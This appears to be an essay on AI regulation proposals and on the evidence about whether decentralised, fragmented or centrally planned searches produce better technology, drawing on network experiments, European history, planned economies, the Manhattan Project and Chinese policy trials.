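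In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside them. A "speed limit" would restrict how quickly AI systems can help build their successors. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used for this work, and Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

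Amodei also wants limits on the regulator. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) summarises an earlier proposal that would let the government block models above a certain amount of computing power, but only because of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that might speed up those dangers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that federal law should be a floor and that states should mostly be free to go further. This partly resembles Ostrom's overlapping authorities, since a weak federal regulator would not prevent stricter rules elsewhere.

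David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by making it too expensive for competitors to enter the market (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). There are grounds for suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic had also called for a pause earlier, days after confidentially filing to go public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

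Whether the rules would protect Anthropic from competition depends on their details. If testing a model costs $5 million, it adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run but 83% to that of a $6 million one. A threshold can exempt small developers, but Buterin warns that thresholds go out of date. A 2024 California bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek produced one of the best models of the time for about $6 million. If regulators lower the threshold to catch cheap but dangerous models, they will also catch more small companies.

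The speed limit could have the opposite effect. Making companies wait before they use a strong model to help build its successor holds back the company with the strongest model most, and could prevent a 10% lead from becoming an elevenfold one, whereas a simultaneous freeze would preserve every company's relative position. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to have somebody else write the rules, but they do not show that a speed limit would be useless.

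Sacks wants product liability lawsuits, rather than a system of approvals, to discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The article also reports that strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks says of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

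Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and his case is supported for very large harms because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a one in a thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million. Sacks's approach works much better for harms that the company could pay for in full.

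Mowshowitz criticises Amodei from the other side. He agrees that liability is necessary but not enough, yet he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company's own racing encourages others to race. He also complains that Amodei mostly asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. If that assertion is wrong, a delay of 60 to 90 days between models may achieve little.

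### Whether defence can keep up

Defenders may have to protect everyone, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. How serious this is depends on the kind of attack, and epidemics are a relatively favourable case. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which air filters already slow the virus, pocket devices detect it, and 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when they should. Write c for the share of people who follow this advice. If each case would otherwise infect three others, filters halve that number, and the advice cuts transmission by 70% among those who follow it, then

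new infections per case = 1.5 × (1 − 0.7c).

At 60% this is 0.87, so the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters it would be 1.74, and the outbreak would grow unless about 95% of people followed the advice. With the filters, 48% is enough. Defence can therefore succeed here without anyone giving orders, even if many people do nothing.

Favouring defence is harder in software. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. Suppose that attackers and defenders each have an independent probability p of finding any given flaw in a program, and that defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers can then use a given flaw with probability p(1 − p), which rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls.

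| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Giving everyone better tools helps defenders in the end, but it makes matters worse at first, and an attacker may need only one remaining flaw. If a head start lets defenders find 99% of the flaws while attackers still find only 10%, the chance of at least one usable flaw falls from 63% to about 10%.

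Anthropic tried something like this in 2026 with its model Mythos. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic declined to release it publicly, and instead gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. But somebody has to choose those organisations, and may leave out defenders such as small hospitals. Naam's case for broad access is strongest for these defenders, provided that they can repair flaws as fast as attackers exploit them.

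### Deciding what is defensive

Nielsen expects it to be very difficult to classify technologies as offensive or defensive, because most of them can be both. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A vaccine saves lives, but a group that has one can let others die by withholding it. Even missile defences can encourage attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit theirs, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

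Buterin admits that any classification will be imperfect. He compares "defence" to "freedom", which people use to guide policy although they disagree about what it includes. An imperfect classification is good enough for deciding what to encourage, because if a funder mistakes a mixed technology for a defensive one, others can still fund something better. It is a much worse basis for prohibition, because one official's mistake could stop everyone from developing a technology.

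Encouragement costs money, and Nielsen thinks d/acc does not explain how to make safety profitable enough. The makers of Covid vaccines, he says, captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin's answer is to fund public goods in ways that do not give one official the choice of projects. Under quadratic funding, contributors and a sponsor together give a project

total = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)².

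Under quadratic funding, a hundred people who give $1 each secure $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 secures only $100. A sponsor pays the difference, so broad support counts for more than wealth. But Buterin concedes that this method can become a popularity contest that neglects obscure but essential work. Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others. More people then help decide what counts as useful defence, though somebody still has to choose the jurors.

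These methods support good projects better than they stop bad ones. Buterin noticed that quadratic funding could, in the extreme, pay for both sides of a war. When he let contributors to one programme spend money to reduce a project's funding, many hated it. He concluded that decentralised ways to deal with harm are very hard to design, and that even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

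This weakness matters most for what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be trivial to make and could threaten civilisation. He notes that people responded well to acid rain and ozone damage because governance improved as the threats grew. But those threats developed slowly enough for people to react. If recipes for ruin exist, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world, Nielsen thinks the only sensible policy is not to discover them. He considers d/acc a good start that does not explain how to do this. Better funding can draw most researchers towards safer work, but somebody would need the authority to stop the few who keep looking.

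## Do many independent searchers find better solutions?

Verdon and Buterin both assume that many people searching separately will find better technologies than a single planner would. Fisher's theorem cannot show this, since it covers only selection among existing designs. Researchers have tested a related idea in computer simulations and laboratory games where a group looks for the best solution to a puzzle and each member's view of the others' work is controlled. Most of these studies compare searchers who share everything at once with searchers who share less, and the results conflict.

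### The NK model

Many of the simulations use the NK model, a type of fitness landscape that the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed in the 1980s. A design consists of N choices, each with two options, which gives 2ᴺ possible designs. How much each choice contributes to quality depends on that choice and on K others. The quality of the design is the average of the N contributions, which researchers usually draw at random.

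If K is 0, the choices do not affect one another. A designer can settle them one at a time, and every improvement leads towards the single best design. As K rises, changing one choice alters the contributions of others, so improving one part of the design can make another worse. The landscape then has many local peaks, which are designs that no single change can improve. When every choice affects every other, the average number of local peaks is 2ᴺ ÷ (N + 1). With ten choices, that is about 93 peaks among 1,024 designs, and only one of those peaks is the best design.

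A small example with N = 3 and K = 1 shows how a searcher gets stuck. Suppose a machine has three components, each available in an old or a new version. The first component depends on the second, the second on the third and the third on the first. A component contributes 6 if it and the one it depends on are both old, 9 if both are new, and 3 if they don't match.

| New components | Contributions | Quality |
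|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| One | 6, 3, 3 | 4 |
| Two | 9, 3, 3 | 5 |
| Three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 |

Changing any single component of the old machine makes it worse. An engineer who starts with that machine, changes one component at a time and accepts only improvements therefore stays at 6 and never discovers the machine that scores 9. An engineer who happens to start with two new components reaches that machine in one step. If each engineer always makes the most helpful single change, four of the eight possible starting designs lead to 9 and the other four lead to 6.

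One engineer with a random starting design therefore has an even chance of finding the best machine. If ten work separately, the chance that at least one finds it is 99.9%, which is the usual benefit of parallel trials. But suppose the ten compare their starting designs and all copy the highest-scoring one before they improve anything. The old machine scores 6 and a machine with two new components scores 5, so the engineers who were closest to the best machine may abandon their designs for the old one. The group's chance of finding the best machine falls to about 79%.

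### Sharing quickly and sharing slowly

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied the same effect on a larger scale. They gave a hundred simulated agents an NK problem with 20 choices, each affected by five others. In each round, an agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had a better solution. Otherwise it tried one random change and kept it if it helped. In some runs every agent could see all the others, while in other runs the agents were arranged in a line and could see only those next to them.

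The well-connected groups did better early on because a good solution reached everyone at once. They then settled on a single peak and stopped improving. The poorly connected groups still had agents on different peaks and eventually reached higher ones. Over intermediate periods, moderately connected groups did best. Slow communication helped only on hard problems, because a landscape with one peak has no lower peak to get stuck on.

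In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for its most rewarding point. The map had many minor peaks, which should have favoured slow communication. Instead, groups whose networks spread information quickly did better than groups whose networks spread it slowly. People who shared results also did better on average than people who searched alone, as expected.

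The sociologist Damon Centola discounts this result in *The network science of collective intelligence* (2022). He objects that Mason and Watts recruited casual online workers, who poorly represent professional researchers competing under time pressure. He adds that the game let players see which solutions were popular across the whole group, whereas the theory assumes that people see only their own contacts' solutions.

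In *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), Brackbill and Centola tried to correct both faults by recruiting data scientists for an online competition. In each trial, they gave the same problem to two teams. In one team, everyone saw everyone else's solutions. In the other, information spread more slowly because it had to pass along a chain of neighbours. The slower network did better in all eight trials, which would happen once in 256 times if the two networks were equally good.

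Centola helped run the rival experiment, so he is not a neutral judge. He calls Mason and Watts's results "inconsistent", although they reported a clear advantage for fast networks. But neither result looks like an accident. More likely, the two experiments put people in different situations, and the best network depends on the situation.

### Combining separate discoveries

Mason and Watts's players were looking for a single point on a map, but inventors often build on earlier inventions and combine them. A bench vice, for example, combines a screw with a lever. Derex and Boyd (2016) designed a game with this feature in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. Groups of six students had 72 attempts to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures produced a new ingredient, and each new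 ingredient led to a separate line of discoveries, A or B. Players could take three steps along either line alone, but the fourth step required the third discovery from both.

In 12 groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each attempt. Another 12 groups each split into three pairs. Partners saw only each other's work for the first 36 attempts. After that, players took turns visiting other pairs for three attempts at a time.

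The fully connected groups did better early on, but they stopped improving after an average of 35 attempts. Half of them reached the third step of line A and a third reached the third step of line B, but none reached both. Once a group had made progress on one line, its remedies scored higher than anything a beginner on the other line could make, so nobody had a reason to start on the other line. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached the third step of both lines, and all seven then combined them. If the two arrangements were equally good, a split as uneven as seven to none would occur only about once in 220 experiments.

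Separation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs had chosen the same line. In the other two, some pairs started on different lines but switched after seeing a more rewarding one during the visits. The game was also designed to reward combination, so the experiment shows that full sharing can prevent useful combinations, but not how often real technologies depend on them.

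Isolation did little harm in this game because any player could learn another's recipe with a click. Real skills are harder to pass on, and Derex and Boyd note that small, isolated groups are more likely to lose them. The best level of contact is probably somewhere between isolation and full connection. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) supports this with a later simulation, in which knowledge accumulated fastest when the population was partly fragmented.

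Some hunter-gatherer societies have a similar structure. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of research on animals, humans and machines, describes camps of BaYaka people in central Africa that develop some of their knowledge separately and exchange it occasionally. The BaYaka use 32 of the medicinal plants covered by one study, and no individual knew all 32. This fits the theory, but it does not show that the BaYaka would know less if their camps were in constant contact.

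### Taking breaks from one another

People can also stay partly independent by sharing their results less often. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. This is the travelling salesperson problem, which has many local peaks because changing only one leg of a route cannot improve it. Players had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds. They saw their partners' latest routes every round, every third round, or never.

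In a second set of trials, the computer also saved each player's best route so that she could reload it. The last column of the table gives the results with this feature, and the other two give the results without it.

| Players saw partners' routes | Different routes tried | Groups that found the shortest route | With saved routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 21.4 | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 27.5 | 48.3% | 39.3% |
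| Never | 30.5 | 44.1% | 38.1% |

Without saved routes, groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups with constant contact. They did not find it significantly more often than isolated players, but their average route was much better because people with poor routes could copy good ones. Even the player with the best route benefited from seeing her partners' worse routes, because after two rounds of separate work those routes were more likely to contain correct stretches that hers lacked.

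Once the computer saved people's best routes, the advantage of occasional contact disappeared. Players went back to their saved routes and tried fewer new ones, so their partners had less to learn from them. Engineers nearly always keep their best designs, so the trials with saved routes are closer to ordinary engineering. In those trials, how often people shared made almost no difference to the chance of finding the best solution.

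### Why the results differ

Problem difficulty explains part of the conflict. In number-guessing experiments, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, found that tight local cliques did better when the problem required broad exploration, while networks with more long-distance links did better when it required less. Difficulty depends on how people can move around the landscape as well as on how many peaks it has. Derex and Boyd point out that Mason and Watts's players could jump to any point on the map at any time. A lucky guess could move one player from a poor solution to a better one, and a fast network then let everyone else follow. In the remedy game, players could not use a guess to skip the earlier discoveries.

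How well sharing works also depends on the time available. In both Lazer and Friedman's simulation and the remedy game, well-connected groups did better at first and worse later. If the remedy game had ended after 30 attempts, full sharing would have seemed better. A company that needs a working product next year may reasonably copy the best existing one, even if an industry where every company does this will eventually run out of new ideas.

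How people copy can reverse the result. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated agents with different rules for learning from others. Slow networks did better when agents copied the most successful agent they could see. Fast networks did better when agents adopted the most common solution, according to *What Makes Groups Successful?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study. A likely reason is that following the majority already slows the spread of new solutions, since several agents have to adopt one before it looks popular, so the group has less need for a slow network.

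People can also help one another without copying. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated 16 agents with different skills on the kind of terrain that Mason and Watts used. An agent could copy a more successful neighbour or collaborate by asking its neighbours what improvements they could see from its own position. When agents only copied, those in a line did better than those in a fully connected network, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. When they only collaborated, the fully connected network did better, as in Mason and Watts's experiments.

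Akçakır and colleagues think this explains the conflict between the two earlier studies, but the explanation is incomplete. Mason and Watts's players could see where their neighbours had searched and what they had found, but could not ask them for advice. The players may have done more than copy, for example by searching between two promising points, but a simulation cannot show that they did. Akçakır and colleagues call for an experiment in which people can only copy.

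On hard problems in this simulation, the best solution found by agents who only copied was worse than the best found by agents who never communicated. But copying raised the average, because the rest of the group could use what the most successful member had found. The best solution matters more to an engineering team that needs one breakthrough, while the average matters a great deal for a country's hospitals. The groups that did well on both measures collaborated first and copied later, and they did better in a fully connected network than in a line. The advice to keep searchers apart therefore applies mainly to those who would otherwise copy one another too soon.

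Solving a problem may also require searching for both information and theories to explain it. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), an experiment with 16-person networks, found that people in tight clusters gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. Splitting a research community into close-knit groups could therefore make it better at collecting evidence but worse at interpreting it.

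Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about simulated scientists who test rival theories and share their data. Kevin Zollman found that such scientists may reach the truth more reliably if they communicate less, because misleading early results then do not put everyone off a good theory. But *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that this benefit disappears when the model's numerical assumptions change. Anyone applying these findings to a real industry has to show that it resembles the cases in which less contact helped, and nobody can tell in advance whether it does.

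### Who may act, and what failure costs

All these studies vary who sees whose results, but every participant is free to try any solution and none can stop another from doing so. The studies therefore provide evidence about the diversity of trials, but little about whether authority should be dispersed, which is what supporters and opponents of decentralised development disagree about.

A central authority could create the arrangements that worked best. Derex and Boyd decided which players met and when, and Bernstein and colleagues switched contact on and off on a schedule. A company or research agency could give several teams the same problem and bring them together every few months. But independent firms that all copy the leader would resemble the fully connected groups.

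A supporter of decentralisation can reply that rival firms keep secrets, so competition keeps searchers separate without anyone planning it, whereas a planner might merge the teams to save money or close the one whose early results looked worst. This may well be true, but the experiments did not test it because they included no firms or planners.

Centola concludes that groups usually solve difficult problems better when their communication is decentralised and slow. But *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* gives evidence that central hubs can help too, provided that information flows both ways between the hub and everyone else. A hub that passes on information, such as a scientific journal, does not need the authority to decide what laboratories may try.

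Failure also did little harm in the experiments. Bernstein and colleagues paid players 50 cents for each round in which they found the shortest route and deducted nothing for a terrible one. In Derex and Boyd's game, a useless remedy lowered a student's score but harmed no patients. The experiments therefore had a built-in cap on losses, a condition that critics say dangerous technologies do not meet.

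When the worst design affects everyone, searching independently makes a disaster more likely, even though it also helps the group find the best design. Sharing information could help such a group, as long as someone recognised a dangerous design from the plans before anyone built it.

One experiment did include a simulated danger. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020) put 2,480 people into 108 groups and had them decide whether to evacuate before a possible disaster. When the danger was real, people who could communicate were less likely to leave than isolated people, because false reassurance spread through the group. When there was no danger, communication prevented needless evacuations. This suggests that connected groups may be slow to react to a real threat. But no player's decision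 could cause the disaster, so the experiment did not test the argument about dangerous technologies. A test would need a game in which one person's trial could end it for everybody, with some groups free to act and others able to veto a trial.

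## Did political and economic fragmentation speed up technology?

Supporters of decentralised development rely mainly on two historical comparisons, one between divided Europe and unified China and the other between market and planned economies. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these cases involve rulers, ministries and companies that could stop other people from trying new ideas. But nobody randomly assigned countries to these systems, so the countries being compared differ in many other ways.

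### Rival states in Europe

The economic historian Eric Jones called early modern Europe's many competing governments the "States system". Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, argues in Aeon's *How Europe became so rich* (2020) that these governments had to compete for the best thinkers and craftsmen. People who offended one ruler could move to another's territory. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr gives the example of the humanist Erasmus, who moved between Leuven, England and Basel and also spent time in Turin and Venice. Mokyr argues in *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development* that political fragmentation made it almost impossible for rulers and organised religion to suppress unorthodox ideas.

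Political fragmentation helped Galileo publish his last book. In 1633 the Roman Inquisition condemned him for defending the view that the Earth moves round the Sun, confined him to his house and banned the printing of his work. He then wrote a book on the strength of materials and the motion of falling bodies, which a printer in Leiden published in 1638. Leiden was in the Protestant Dutch Republic, where the Inquisition had no power.

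If each ruler has an 80% chance of suppressing an idea, it has a 20% chance of surviving under a single ruler. With ten rulers who decide independently, the chance that at least one tolerates it is about 89%. This is the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse, and it protects harmful ideas as much as good ones. If all ten rulers obey the same church, their decisions are no longer independent, and the chance falls back towards 20%. Bray (2017), in *Mokyr on Enlightenment*, quotes Mokyr's view that "fairly minor rewrites of history" could have left Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas.

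Mokyr adds that Europe was divided politically but not intellectually. Scholars wrote for readers across the continent, and printing and better postal services carried their work over borders. Europe therefore somewhat resembled the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game, which worked separately but could learn from one another.

The historian Walter Scheidel takes a broader view of fragmentation. In a passage quoted in Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, he identifies "competitive fragmentation of power" as the essential condition for Europe's breakthroughs. This includes conflicts between church and state and between cities and magnates, as well as between countries. His broader thesis is plausible but harder to test, because most societies have had some rivalries of this kind.

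### Why Europe stayed divided

Inventiveness might instead have caused the fragmentation, for example by making small trading states rich enough to defend themselves. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023) tested whether geography alone could have kept Europe divided. They split the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk in radius, and simulated the period from 1000 BCE to 1500 CE in five-year steps. Every hexagon starts as an independent state. Fertile hexagons get into more conflicts, the winner of a war annexes the disputed hexagon, and border areas sometimes secede.

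If two states have total farm output A and B, and d measures how difficult the terrain and climate are, then

chance that the first state wins = A ÷ [(A + B) × (1 + d)].

On easy ground, d is zero, so two equally matched states each have a one in two chance of conquering the other. In very rugged country, d is 2, so each state's chance falls to one in six, and two wars in three end without a conquest.

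Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times and measured unification by adding the squares of the states' shares of a region. A single state scores 1, and five equal states score 0.2. China passed 0.5 after about 1,500 simulated years and was close to 1 by the end, while Europe was still at about 0.2. China is more mountainous than Europe, but it has a large, fertile northern plain that mountains do not divide, and one state could conquer the rest from there. China still unified first when the researchers removed either the obstacles or the differences in farmland. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the researchers removed both.

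The model leaves out inventions and any effect of economic growth on military power, so although it explains why Europe was divided, it cannot show that division made Europe inventive. It does support the thesis indirectly, because if geography caused the division, inventiveness need not have. But the same geography could have encouraged growth in other ways, for example by giving Europe a long coastline for trade.

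The simplest version also made some large errors, producing big states in sub-Saharan Africa and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States. The results matched history more closely after the researchers allowed for tropical disease, Africa's relative isolation and the slow spread of maize through the Americas. These corrections are reasonable, but the researchers chose them knowing what the answer should be.

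### Was fragmentation the cause?

Mokyr lists almost constant war, protectionism and failures of coordination among the harms of Europe's political fragmentation, although he reports that many scholars now think the benefits were larger in the long run. The several million people killed in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) did not share in those benefits. Europe could recover from its wars because muskets and cannon could not destroy the whole continent. Losses in a war between states with nuclear weapons would not be limited in the same way.

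Other divided regions did not industrialise first. Southeast Asia was more fragmented than Europe, both in the simulations and in history. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that Europe had medium-sized states while Southeast Asia had many tiny, fragile ones. They add that other researchers consider medium-sized states important to Europe's development. Very small states may well be too weak to shelter a neighbour's dissidents. But this changes the claim from "more fragmentation is better" to "a moderate amount is best", and historians chose that amount by looking at Europe.

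The comparison covers only five parts of Eurasia, so coincidence is hard to rule out. Two of the five, Europe and Southeast Asia, were persistently fragmented. If the Industrial Revolution had been equally likely to begin in any of the five, there would have been a 40% chance of it beginning in a fragmented one.

China's history is mixed evidence. It was unified for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911, so it had long periods of division without an industrial revolution. It could also be inventive under one government. Bi Sheng made movable type in the 1040s, about four centuries before Gutenberg, when the Song dynasty ruled most of China. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that the value of a centralised empire depended on the level of technology. Examinations in the Confucian classics could staff an efficient bureaucracy for a farming society but could not produce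 a scientific revolution.

The Industrial Revolution began inside one state, Britain, which had merged the English and Scottish markets in 1707. Supporters of the thesis can answer that British inventors drew on ideas from all over Europe. Denis Papin, a French Protestant who had worked in Paris and London, described a steam-driven piston in 1690 while living in Germany. Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine in England in 1712, though nobody knows whether he had read Papin. Even if he had, a large unified market may have mattered as much as the freedom to move between states.

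### Breakthroughs in planned economies

Planned economies provide a more direct test because their governments decided which factories and products would exist. In *Innovation and Dynamism*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai traces revolutionary innovations to the country and company that first brought them to market. He credits capitalist economies with every revolutionary civilian product, and socialist economies with new military products at most.

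The planned economies' score of zero is unlikely to be chance. If they had contributed a tenth of the world's innovations on average, a list of 50 independent ones would contain none of theirs only about once in 200 times. But the result depends on how innovations are counted, and counting first commercial sales favours economies whose companies exist to sell things. The Czech chemist Otto Wichterle made soft contact lenses at home in 1961 with parts from a children's construction set, and an American company brought them to a mass market ten years later. The Soviet Union had also connected the first nuclear power station to an electricity grid in 1954, an achievement that is hard to call purely military.

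Which innovations count as revolutionary is also a matter of judgement, and a list of breakthroughs includes only the best results. A fuller comparison would have to subtract harmful products such as leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which companies in market economies introduced.

Planned economies differed from market economies in more than the number of people making decisions. They were generally poorer, and Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to them. Kornai gives five reasons for capitalism's success: people can start projects on their own initiative, success brings enormous rewards, firms compete, many experiments take place, and investors have spare capital for uncertain ventures. A planned economy lacks all five, so its failure cannot show which of them matters most. If the main obstacle was the lack of rewards, for example, a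 central authority that paid inventors well might have done much better.

Divided Germany is a fairer comparison, since both halves began with the same engineering tradition. West German car makers kept bringing out new models, while the East German state firm built the Trabant 601 from 1964 until 1990 with few important changes. Its engineers had designed replacements, but the party leadership cancelled them, and the engineers had no rival company to take their ideas to. Their case illustrates Hayek's argument for separate decision-makers better than a count of inventions does.

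An authority can shut down a whole science. In 1948 the Soviet government suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. When Soviet biologists returned to genetics in the 1960s, they could learn from colleagues in countries where Lysenko had no power. If one government had controlled biology everywhere, nobody would have kept the work going.

### A central programme with several routes

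Central programmes have sometimes succeeded, most famously in the American effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War. According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the responsible committee could not identify a clear front-runner among four methods of producing the necessary uranium or plutonium, so in May 1942 it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. Three separated the rare, usable form of uranium from the common one, and the fourth made plutonium in a reactor.

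Lenfle (2011) records in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that James Conant, one of the scientific leaders of the American atomic bomb programme, warned that dropping some methods early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". A British committee had been less cautious. Its 1941 report recommended only gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other methods, including plutonium, though it helped persuade the Americans that a bomb was possible.

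| Route | Early decision | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Full-scale plant | Ran late, then became the middle stage of uranium production |
| Electromagnetic separation | Full-scale plant | Final stage for the Hiroshima bomb's uranium |
| Plutonium reactor | Full-scale plant | Supplied the Nagasaki bomb |
| Centrifuge | Limited support from November 1942 | No expansion after January 1944 |
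| Thermal diffusion | Rejected at first | Added in 1944 as the first stage of uranium production |

This variety helped in 1944, when no uranium plant was producing pure enough material and tests showed that the simplest bomb design, which fires one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium. A small group had already been studying a second design, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, reorganised the laboratory within two weeks to concentrate on this design, which worked in July 1945. The leaders also stopped treating the uranium methods as competitors and connected the plants in a chain, so that each one further enriched what the previous one had produced.

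The project is therefore strong evidence that one authority can keep a wide variety of trials going. The authority could even use rivalry, since Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes keen competition among the laboratories working on different methods. But the same page reports that the committee considered backing only the electromagnetic method before Conant dissuaded it. If he had failed, there would have been no gaseous diffusion plant to rely on later.

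The Manhattan Project also benefited from work its leaders did not control. They had rejected thermal diffusion, but the physicist Philip Abelson was developing it separately for the US Navy. When Oppenheimer suggested in June 1944 that it could serve as a first stage of uranium enrichment, the Army hired a firm to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant in 90 days. The Navy and the Army belonged to the same government, so the example supports having several budgets and several people who can approve work more than it supports a free market.

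The power to stop a trial can hold back a useful technology, as the history of the centrifuge shows. The Nuclear Museum quotes Conant calling it the "weakest horse", though its supporters fought long and bitterly to keep it. The Department of Energy reports that the centrifuge's seals, motors and bearings kept failing, so the bomb project's leaders were probably right to restrict it when they needed a bomb quickly. After the war, however, captured German and Austrian scientists developed a workable centrifuge in the Soviet Union, and centrifuges now enrich nearly all the world's reactor fuel. The method survived because the United States could not close it down everywhere. Its revival took place in a planned economy, which is evidence against the view that such economies cannot innovate.

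Lenfle attributes the Manhattan Project's parallel strategy to urgency. With more time, its leaders would probably have done more basic research before building anything. They also had plenty of money, and everyone knew what success would look like. Most new technologies lack such an agreed target. A planning board in 1970 could not have run five parallel routes to the social network, because nobody had yet asked for one. The Manhattan Project is also famous because it worked, so a fair assessment of central programmes would include disappointments such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which the government began in 1982 and ended a decade later with little commercial success.

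### Local trials, central choices

In China's policy experiments, a ministry asks a few cities, counties or provinces to try a new policy, and the central government then decides whether to extend it nationwide. The trials concern things like insurance and taxes, but they raise the same problem of how an authority learns from results that others produce.

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. Of these, 46.1% never became national policy, so the trials did filter policies. The government extended one reform of county finances to 1,246 counties in more than ten waves before abandoning it. A mistake in a few counties also does much less damage than the same mistake nationwide.

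The choice of sites distorted what the government learned. Test sites are officially supposed to represent the country, but in 80.7% of the experiments they were richer on average than the places left out. Random selection would have produced a figure closer to half. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' incentives, such as local politicians' hopes of promotion and ministers' ties to particular regions. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested during a trial, and the extra spending stopped when the policy went national.

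Suppose a policy costs 3% of income everywhere but raises incomes only in the richest third of the country, by 6%. A trial in rich cities would show a net gain of 3%. The average place would gain only 2% before the cost, so adopting the policy nationwide would cause an average net loss of 1%.

Wang and Yang find that the central government only partly corrected for such errors. It was more likely to adopt a policy if the trial had taken place in favourable places, or if a test site had received a windfall from land sales during the trial that was unrelated to the policy's merits. After policies went national, places that resembled the test sites gained more from them than other places did.

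Central design does not inevitably produce these biases. Wang and Yang cite research that found little bias in where two international research organisations ran trials of cash payments and small loans. They also mention that the American states that adopt new policies first are not an especially favourable sample, even though nobody selects them. The Chinese problem seems to come from letting people whose careers depend on a trial choose where it happens and how much to spend on it. Companies testing their own products have similar incentives.

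There is also some evidence that centralisation reduced the number of trials. Chinese ministries ran significantly fewer experiments after they took over the staff and budgets of their local offices. The documents may understate the loss, because they do not cover local ideas that the central government never approved.

### Who can start a trial, and who can stop one

The cases differ in how varied the trials were, who was free to start one, and who could close a whole line of work.

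| Case | Variety of trials | Who could start one | Who could close a line of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern Europe | Wide | Anyone who found a patron or printer | No single ruler |
| Planned economies, civilian products | Few reached production | Those whom the plan provided for | The party leadership |
| Manhattan Project | Wide, with one goal | Teams that the leaders chose | The leaders, within their own programme |
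| Chinese policy trials | Wide | Local governments with central approval | The central government |

The Manhattan Project shows that a programme can have a great deal of variety with little dispersed authority. The Trabant and the centrifuge suggest that the main danger of central control is the power to stop work, because even capable people close lines of research that later prove valuable. That danger is smaller if the authority controls only one programme or country and others can continue the work.

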